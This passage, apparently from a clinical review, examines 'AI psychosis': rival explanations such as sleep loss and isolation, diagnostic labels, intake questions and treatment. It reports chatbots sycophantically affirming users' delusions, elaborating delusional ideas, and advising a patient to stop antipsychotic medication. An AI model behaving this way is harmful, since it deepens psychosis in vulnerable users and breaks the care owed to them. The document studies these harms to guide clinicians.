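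Before chatbots, people in the early stages of a first psychosis often typed questions about their delusional perceptions into search engines, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Some would presumably now ask ChatGPT. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that the vulnerability leads to heavy use, which then makes the condition worse, so both answers to Sarma's chicken-and-egg question could be true.

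Dated records could help separate the two explanations. If heavy use is only a symptom, other signs of illness, such as shorter sleep, unusual spending or a flood of messages to friends, should appear before it or at the same time, and the user's first long conversations should already contain the delusion. If sycophancy is causing the harm, some people should have used a chatbot heavily for weeks while sleeping and behaving normally, with their ideas becoming stranger only after the chatbot praised those ideas. The UCSF comparison of chat logs with medical records could supply these dates. According to UCSF Magazine, it will also examine whether people write more, or differently, when they are ill.

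The order of events won't settle every case, because the earliest stage of psychosis can go unnoticed. A better test would compare people who were equally ill and used chatbots equally heavily, but whose chatbots differed in how much they agreed with them. If heavy use is merely a symptom, both groups should get worse at the same rate.

### Lost sleep and isolation

Nearly all the patients in the published case reports were short of sleep, so sleep loss, rather than the chatbot, may have made them ill. Someone who stayed up for three nights playing a video game might have become just as ill, probably with delusions about the game.

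In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard proposes that chatbots could worsen mania without confirming any false belief, by keeping people awake, lifting an already elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts or encouraging sexual impulsiveness. He tried this out by pretending to be at least mildly manic with the free version of ChatGPT. It helped him flirt by text with a waitress he had met at a family dinner, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He admits that he was trying to prove a point and may have steered the chatbot toward these replies. The exchange shows what ChatGPT could write to someone who behaved that way, but not how it would affect someone with mania, because he was only pretending.

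If lost sleep is the real cause, people who use an agreeable chatbot for hours a day but sleep normally should be at no extra risk, and a blunt chatbot that keeps someone up all night should be as dangerous as a flattering one. Researchers could test both predictions by matching sleep data from phones or watches with chat logs. A chatbot that stopped responding at midnight would help if lost sleep were the problem, but it would do little to prevent harm from flattery during the day.

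Isolation is harder to treat as a separate explanation. Dohnány's team cites research by OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot use went along with more loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated people. They may have turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, but isolation would also make sycophancy more dangerous. In the physics example, a friend whose doubts carry as much weight as the chatbot's praise would divide the odds by four, canceling one reply. Several such friends might keep a man from ever getting past 4 percent, but a man without them has nothing to offset the chatbot's praise. If isolation acts alone, lonely people should become psychotic at the same rate whether or not their chatbot is agreeable. If it works by removing other opinions, an agreeable chatbot should harm lonely people much more than people with friends.

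### Delusions that borrow the latest technology

On the most skeptical view, the chatbot changes only what the delusion is about. A man who would have believed in 1960 that the television was talking to him now believes that ChatGPT is conscious, and is no more ill than he would have been then. *AI in Psychotherapy* points out that people can have delusions about a technology without using it. The Vanderbilt records support this, since 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

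If this explanation is right, delusions about chatbots should replace older kinds without changing the total number of people with psychosis. As chatbots spread, clinics should see fewer patients who believe that satellites or televisions are controlling them. If chatbots cause additional illness, the new cases should add to the total. Clinics could check this by recording the subject of every patient's delusions for several years, although a small increase would again be hard to detect.

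Chat logs are another clue because they can show who mentioned an idea first. UCSF quotes the chatbot telling Ms. A "The door didn't lock," which elaborated on an idea she had brought up. Soelberg was the one who raised a suspicion about the receipt, but ChatGPT supplied much of the content. A log full of ideas that began with the chatbot would count against simple borrowing. It still wouldn't prove that the person was more ill than they would have been otherwise, because someone looking for hidden messages can find them on a receipt without a chatbot's help.

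### An experiment companies could run

Random assignment could separate the effect of sycophancy from all of these rival explanations. Before a general release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. If OpenAI assigned the versions at random, the two groups should contain similar shares of people who are manic, sleepless, lonely or inclined to suspect new technology. Any later difference in signs of psychosis would then come from the model, and specifically from sycophancy if the versions differed only in how much they agreed with users.

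A company that has made a less sycophantic version could do this ethically by releasing it to half its users a month before the rest. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07 percent of users a week, detecting a difference of about a fifth would take around 600,000 people in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Clinicians would need to review a sample of the conversations without knowing which version each person had, because people may reveal more of their delusions to a chatbot that welcomes them, even if they are no more ill. Recording how late each person stayed up would also show whether the less sycophantic version helped partly because people went to bed earlier.

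## Diagnosis, screening and treatment

Schechner and Jargon reported that by December 2025 some doctors had started asking new patients about AI. Doctors can act on the answers without knowing whether a chatbot caused the illness. But they still have to name the illness, and the name affects what the next doctor, the patient and the family assume.

### Three names

"AI-induced psychosis" is the strongest term because it implies that AI caused the psychosis. Under the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, doctors diagnose a substance-induced psychosis only if the drug can produce the symptoms. Cocaine can, but nobody has established that chatbots can. The term is still common in professional writing. Psychiatric News put it in the title of an October 2025 special report by Adrian Preda, who edits the publication. A year later Psychiatric News applied it to the 28 Vanderbilt patients, although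 the raters there thought a chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three of them.

"AI-associated psychosis" is a safer term, but it is imprecise. It could apply to someone with long-standing schizophrenia who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day, so doctors still need a rule for how closely chatbot use must be linked to the psychosis.

The term "AI-associated delusions" is narrower. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, explain that some researchers propose it because most reported patients have delusions, while hallucinations and disorganized thinking are rare. It would suit the London man better than it would Ms. A, who was disorganized when she reached the hospital, or the 13-year-old girl, who heard voices.

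A 2025 article in WIRED argued that most chatbot-linked cases are not psychosis. But by the usual definition, a person with a fixed delusion is psychotic even without other symptoms. The argument is stronger for people who are only preoccupied with a chatbot or dependent on it. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that the public already applies the term "AI psychosis" to such people and to mania without psychotic symptoms.

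### The case for and against a separate diagnosis

*An Echo Chamber of One* asks whether AI-associated psychosis should become a recognized diagnosis. Recognition might prompt doctors to ask patients about chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues compare this with gaming disorder, which became better known after the diagnostic manuals included it. Shared criteria would also help researchers, who currently count different cases. The Danish team included patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot, while the Vanderbilt team put many such patients in a separate group.

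According to the paper, the greatest benefit might be pressure on AI companies and regulators, even without a formal diagnosis. This is a weak reason to create a diagnosis, because that pressure already exists. In December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General warned leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" AI endangers the public.

Psychiatrists would probably find chatbot-linked psychosis more persuasive as a diagnosis if it looked different from other psychoses, and Au Yeung and colleagues think it often does. Many people with schizophrenia lose interest in company, whereas the people in these reports withdraw from friends but talk intensely to a chatbot. Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their thoughts, but the chatbot users seem to willingly let the chatbot make decisions for them.

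The authors drew this description from press stories and case reports, and added some patterns from their own clinical thinking. They present it as a source of hypotheses, and it can be no more than that. It also fits some patients poorly. For example, they write that nobody has described the classic experiences of outside control in these cases, including the belief that others can receive one's thoughts, but the 13-year-old girl had that belief.

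Existing diagnoses may cover these cases. Some patients may have acute and transient psychotic disorder, which begins suddenly and lasts no more than three months according to ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual. Others may be having a new episode of an illness they already had. Doctors routinely note that a bereavement or a lost job helped to bring on an episode without creating a separate diagnosis for each, and they could record chatbot use the same way.

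A new label could also do harm. Au Yeung and colleagues mention stigma and the possibility that people will reinterpret their experiences after reading about "AI psychosis" or hearing of it from a chatbot. A doctor who has a ready-made explanation may stop looking for others. The 13-year-old turned out to have bipolar disorder, which needs treatment whether or not she has access to her phone.

A separate diagnosis would be easier to justify if these patients recovered differently from others with similar symptoms, for instance if many got well without medication once they stopped using the chatbot. Nobody has made that comparison. Au Yeung and colleagues leave the question open and recommend that psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have been through such episodes first agree on a working definition. DSM-5 set a precedent by listing internet gaming disorder as a condition for further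 study, which gave researchers criteria to test before anyone had to accept the diagnosis.

### What to write in the chart

For now, doctors choose the ordinary diagnosis that fits the symptoms and describe the chatbot use separately. Ms. A left the hospital with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis," and the London man's diagnosis was a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features.

Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* that writing only "uses ChatGPT" in a note gives the next clinician very little information. Their model note describes a patient who uses it for one or two hours a day for emotional support and problem solving, feels understood by it but does not prefer it to people, reports that it has not changed important beliefs or treatment decisions, and copes better with anxiety.

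A useful note about a psychotic patient might record that he began sleeping three hours a night on May 2, started talking to ChatGPT until dawn on May 5, and refused olanzapine on May 12 after ChatGPT advised against it. (The dates are invented.) Notes like that would have given the Vanderbilt raters much more information.

### The proposed intake questions

Keith Sakata told Slow Boring that doctors should ask about AI "the way we ask about alcohol or sleep," both of which can affect psychosis. The University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* reported that Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the university, had begun asking his patients with psychosis about chatbots, although he had not yet treated anyone whose illness a chatbot seemed to have triggered.

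A single yes-or-no question about AI use would achieve little. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) warns that a patient who "talks to AI" may be doing anything from venting about work to disclosing a crisis. Several groups have therefore suggested more specific questions, which overlap a good deal. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous lists questions he developed with clinicians from six continents. Au Yeung and colleagues propose taking a "technological history" along with the medical one, and Hudon's team offers a full interview guide.

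| Question | Why a doctor would want to know |
|---|---|
| Which chatbot, and by text or voice? | Products differ greatly in how readily they endorse delusions |
| How often, and for how long? | Twenty minutes a week and six hours a day are different problems |
| At what hours? | Use at night may be costing the patient sleep |
| What for, and do you keep returning to one subject? | Repeated talk about a mission or discovery is more worrying than homework |
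| Has it replaced people or activities that used to help? | The patient may have lost the friends who would have expressed doubt |
| Has it affected decisions about treatment or medication? | The patient may be skipping doses on its advice |
| What happens when you go without it? | Distress may indicate dependence |
| Would you show me some of the conversation? | The doctor can see what the chatbot actually wrote |

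One particularly good question from Hudon is whether AI has ever responded to the patient's beliefs differently from the way other people did. A patient can answer without admitting that the belief is false, and the answer may reveal both sycophancy by the chatbot and a family argument. Doctors should also ask when the lost sleep, strange ideas and heavy chatbot use each began, since their order bears on Sarma's chicken-and-egg problem.

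Palaniyappan and Krishnadas recommend asking about chatbot use when a young patient who is online a lot seems not to respond to medication. They suggest covering hours of use, reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and secrecy about the conversations.

All of these lists rest on clinical judgment. *The Parallel Consultation* found no validated questions for learning whether patients had consulted AI, what it told them or how the advice affected them. Hudon and colleagues say their guide is a teaching aid, not a screening tool, and they don't think every patient needs all of it. No study has tested whether patients do better when doctors ask. But asking takes little time, and the question about medication can uncover something a doctor can act on the same day.

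Experts disagree about whether clinicians need training to talk with patients about chatbot use. In *JAMA Psychiatry*, Saba and Weeks argue that these conversations are "essential" and that clinicians already have the skills for them, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). Torous is less confident. His team gave more than 100 clinicians a short account of a man who had stopped going to his support groups and spent several hours a night with a chatbot. He reports that most responded with curiosity, but many didn't ask about the amount and pattern of use.

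Torous gives no percentages. The account had already told the clinicians roughly how much the man used the chatbot, which may be why some didn't ask. His team also offers a free course on the subject. Still, 80 percent of psychiatrists in the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

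### The UCSF questionnaire

Karthik Sarma's group at UCSF is developing a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use, like the forms patients fill out about depression or alcohol. It starts from the warning signs psychiatrists use for gambling and gaming, such as hiding the behavior, doing worse at work or school, and trying and failing to stop. Sarma described three additional factors to UCSF Magazine.

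Functional dependence means a person can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot. Relational dependence means a person prefers the chatbot to family or friends, or feels better understood by it than by anyone else. The third factor, AI literacy, covers how often someone believes AI over a human expert and whether they think the chatbot has real feelings or consciousness. Sarma says that none of these is necessarily a problem alone, but that the combination may be concerning.

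Each factor could mislead a doctor who relied on it alone. Many healthy programmers would now struggle to finish a day's work without AI. Ms. A understood language models well and still became ill. Believing that AI is conscious is weak evidence of a delusion because the belief is fairly common. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a July 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10 to 20 percent of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious.

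As of fall 2026, the group had reported no validation of the questionnaire. To validate it, the researchers would need to give it to many people, have clinicians interview them without seeing the scores, and check how well the scores match the clinicians' findings. They would also have to decide what the score should detect and choose a cutoff. If AI-associated psychosis is as rare as the cases recorded at Vanderbilt suggest, a questionnaire that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unaffected people would flag about 385 of them for every person with the condition. The questionnaire is more likely to be useful for finding people whose chatbot use is worth discussing with them.

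### Treatment

Nobody appears to have published a trial of any treatment for AI-associated psychosis. Doctors treat it as they would treat the same symptoms in anyone else. They check for drug use and physical illness, prescribe an antipsychotic if the patient needs one, and try to restore sleep. This is sensible even if the chatbot contributed a great deal, because a patient with untreated bipolar disorder will remain at risk after they stop using it.

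| Treatment | Evidence in psychosis generally | Evidence in AI-associated psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotic medication | Many randomized trials | Case reports |
| Long-acting injections for patients who skip pills | Good evidence that they help prevent relapse | One case report |
| Restoring sleep | Some trials, mainly of therapy for insomnia | Case reports in which other treatment changed too |
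| Limits on chatbot use | None | Case reports in which other treatment changed too |
| Reading transcripts with the patient | None | Expert opinion |
| Validating the patient's experience | Part of talking therapies that researchers have tested as a whole | Expert opinion |

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas chose injections because injections help other patients who miss doses. They acknowledge that there is no specific evidence yet for patients whom a chatbot has talked out of taking their medication.

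Limiting chatbot use is the only measure in the table that directly targets the chatbot's effect. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend structured limits along with better sleep, less drug use and more human support, and they want families to know the early warning signs. TIME reported that stepping away from the chatbot can bring significant improvement, but this claim, like the recommendations, is expert opinion.

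Limits on chatbot use are simplest when the patient agrees to them. Shah and Morrin concede that the "no ChatGPT" rule restricted the London man's right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but they considered it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use at the time, and the rule was temporary and under review. After his first discharge, it continued with his consent. That standard is reasonable for someone who is acutely ill, but it would not justify banning chatbots for every patient with a history of psychosis.

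An abrupt ban can also be dangerous if the patient is attached to the chatbot. The Florida man whose grief over a lost ChatGPT persona ended in his death is an extreme example. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that users told University of British Columbia researchers that hobbies helped them cut back, and that building real-world relationships helped most for those with an emotional attachment. The research relied on people's accounts of their own heavy use and was not about psychosis, but it suggests that doctors should help patients find other company as well as stop using the chatbot.

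How doctors talk about the chatbot also matters. John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but that he can't say the same of ChatGPT. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas told their patient they were worried that the chatbot's advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk. They avoided arguing over whether the chatbot was right, and he could consider their concern without giving up his delusion.

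Julia Sheffield, the Vanderbilt researcher, suggests starting by validating the patient's experience. She hopes patients will then rely on clinicians and family, instead of AI, to make sense of what is happening to them. A doctor can validate the experience without endorsing the belief, for example by telling a man who feels watched that it must be terrifying and asking when the feeling began. Sheffield also advises asking regularly about AI use, because it may be isolating the patient.

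Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that the clinician and patient read excerpts of the chats together to see how the chatbot reinforced the belief. This might help the patient notice that the chatbot praised every idea, including ones that contradicted each other. But rereading the chats could also revive a delusion that had begun to fade, so the timing probably matters. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas had their patient delete his chat history and turn off the chatbot's memory. A team that wants to use the transcript, or to work out later what happened first, should ask the patient for a copy before they delete the history.

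Morrin and colleagues have proposed that patients who have recovered and still want to use a chatbot give it the themes of their earlier delusions, a list of warning signs and permission to intervene gently if they return, according to MindSite News' *AI Fuels Psychosis. Here's How Therapists Can Help Clients Protect Themselves*. The patient could also write a calming message for the chatbot to display if that happens. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) likens this to the notes some people with early dementia write to their future selves.

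The idea respects the patient's choice, but nobody has tested it. A patient who is becoming ill could delete the instructions or switch to another chatbot, and a company would hold a detailed record of that person's delusions. The chatbot might also misread the list and bring up an old delusion when nothing was wrong.

### Professional guidance and the patients who value chatbots

In June 2026, the American Psychological Association published a practical guide for the public, which it summarizes in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. The association advises people to check any medical information with a health professional, ask the chatbot for strategies that follow research-backed therapies, prompt it to challenge their thinking, and keep its use from interfering with sleep, work or social life.

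The advice about sleep is the most relevant to psychosis. Asking a chatbot to challenge them may help people who are well, but someone who is sure that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission is unlikely to ask. Epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) summarizes the advice for clinicians as asking patients about chatbots and watching for dependence or distorted thinking. This is not a guideline for treating psychosis, and no professional body appears to have issued one for AI-associated cases.

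The association does not tell people to give up chatbots, and the benefits reported in its survey of psychologists help explain why. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with a chatbot, 68 percent had patients who felt supported or validated by it, and 41 percent had patients who used it to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36 percent had patients who were becoming dependent, and 15 percent had patients who were developing "distorted thinking or delusions."

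Those are percentages of psychologists, so they can't show how many patients benefit or come to harm. A psychologist with one dependent patient counts the same as one with ten. "Distorted thinking" may also include ordinary symptoms of depression, such as believing one always fails, so fewer than 15 percent of them may have seen actual delusions. Feeling validated isn't always a benefit, since the London man's chatbot also validated him.

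Some patients have little support other than a chatbot. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes part of the demand for chatbots to loneliness, a shortage of clinicians and the cost of care. Hudon and colleagues cite a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, in which a small group said it had interrupted suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on self-reports about one product, and probably few of the students had psychosis. Still, a doctor who bans a chatbot without asking what it does for the patient could take away something important to them.

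In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, calls talking to a chatbot about one's mental health "the opposite of therapy" because the chatbot affirms and flatters. But he also thinks patients could use one to vent about daily life or to decide what to raise at their next therapy session.

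The right limit therefore depends on the patient. A man who is sleepless, grandiose and refusing medication on a chatbot's advice has a strong reason to stop using it for several weeks. A lonely woman whose psychosis has been under control for years might do better to start by agreeing not to use a chatbot after 10 p.m. or ask it about her medication, and reviewing the agreement at each appointment.
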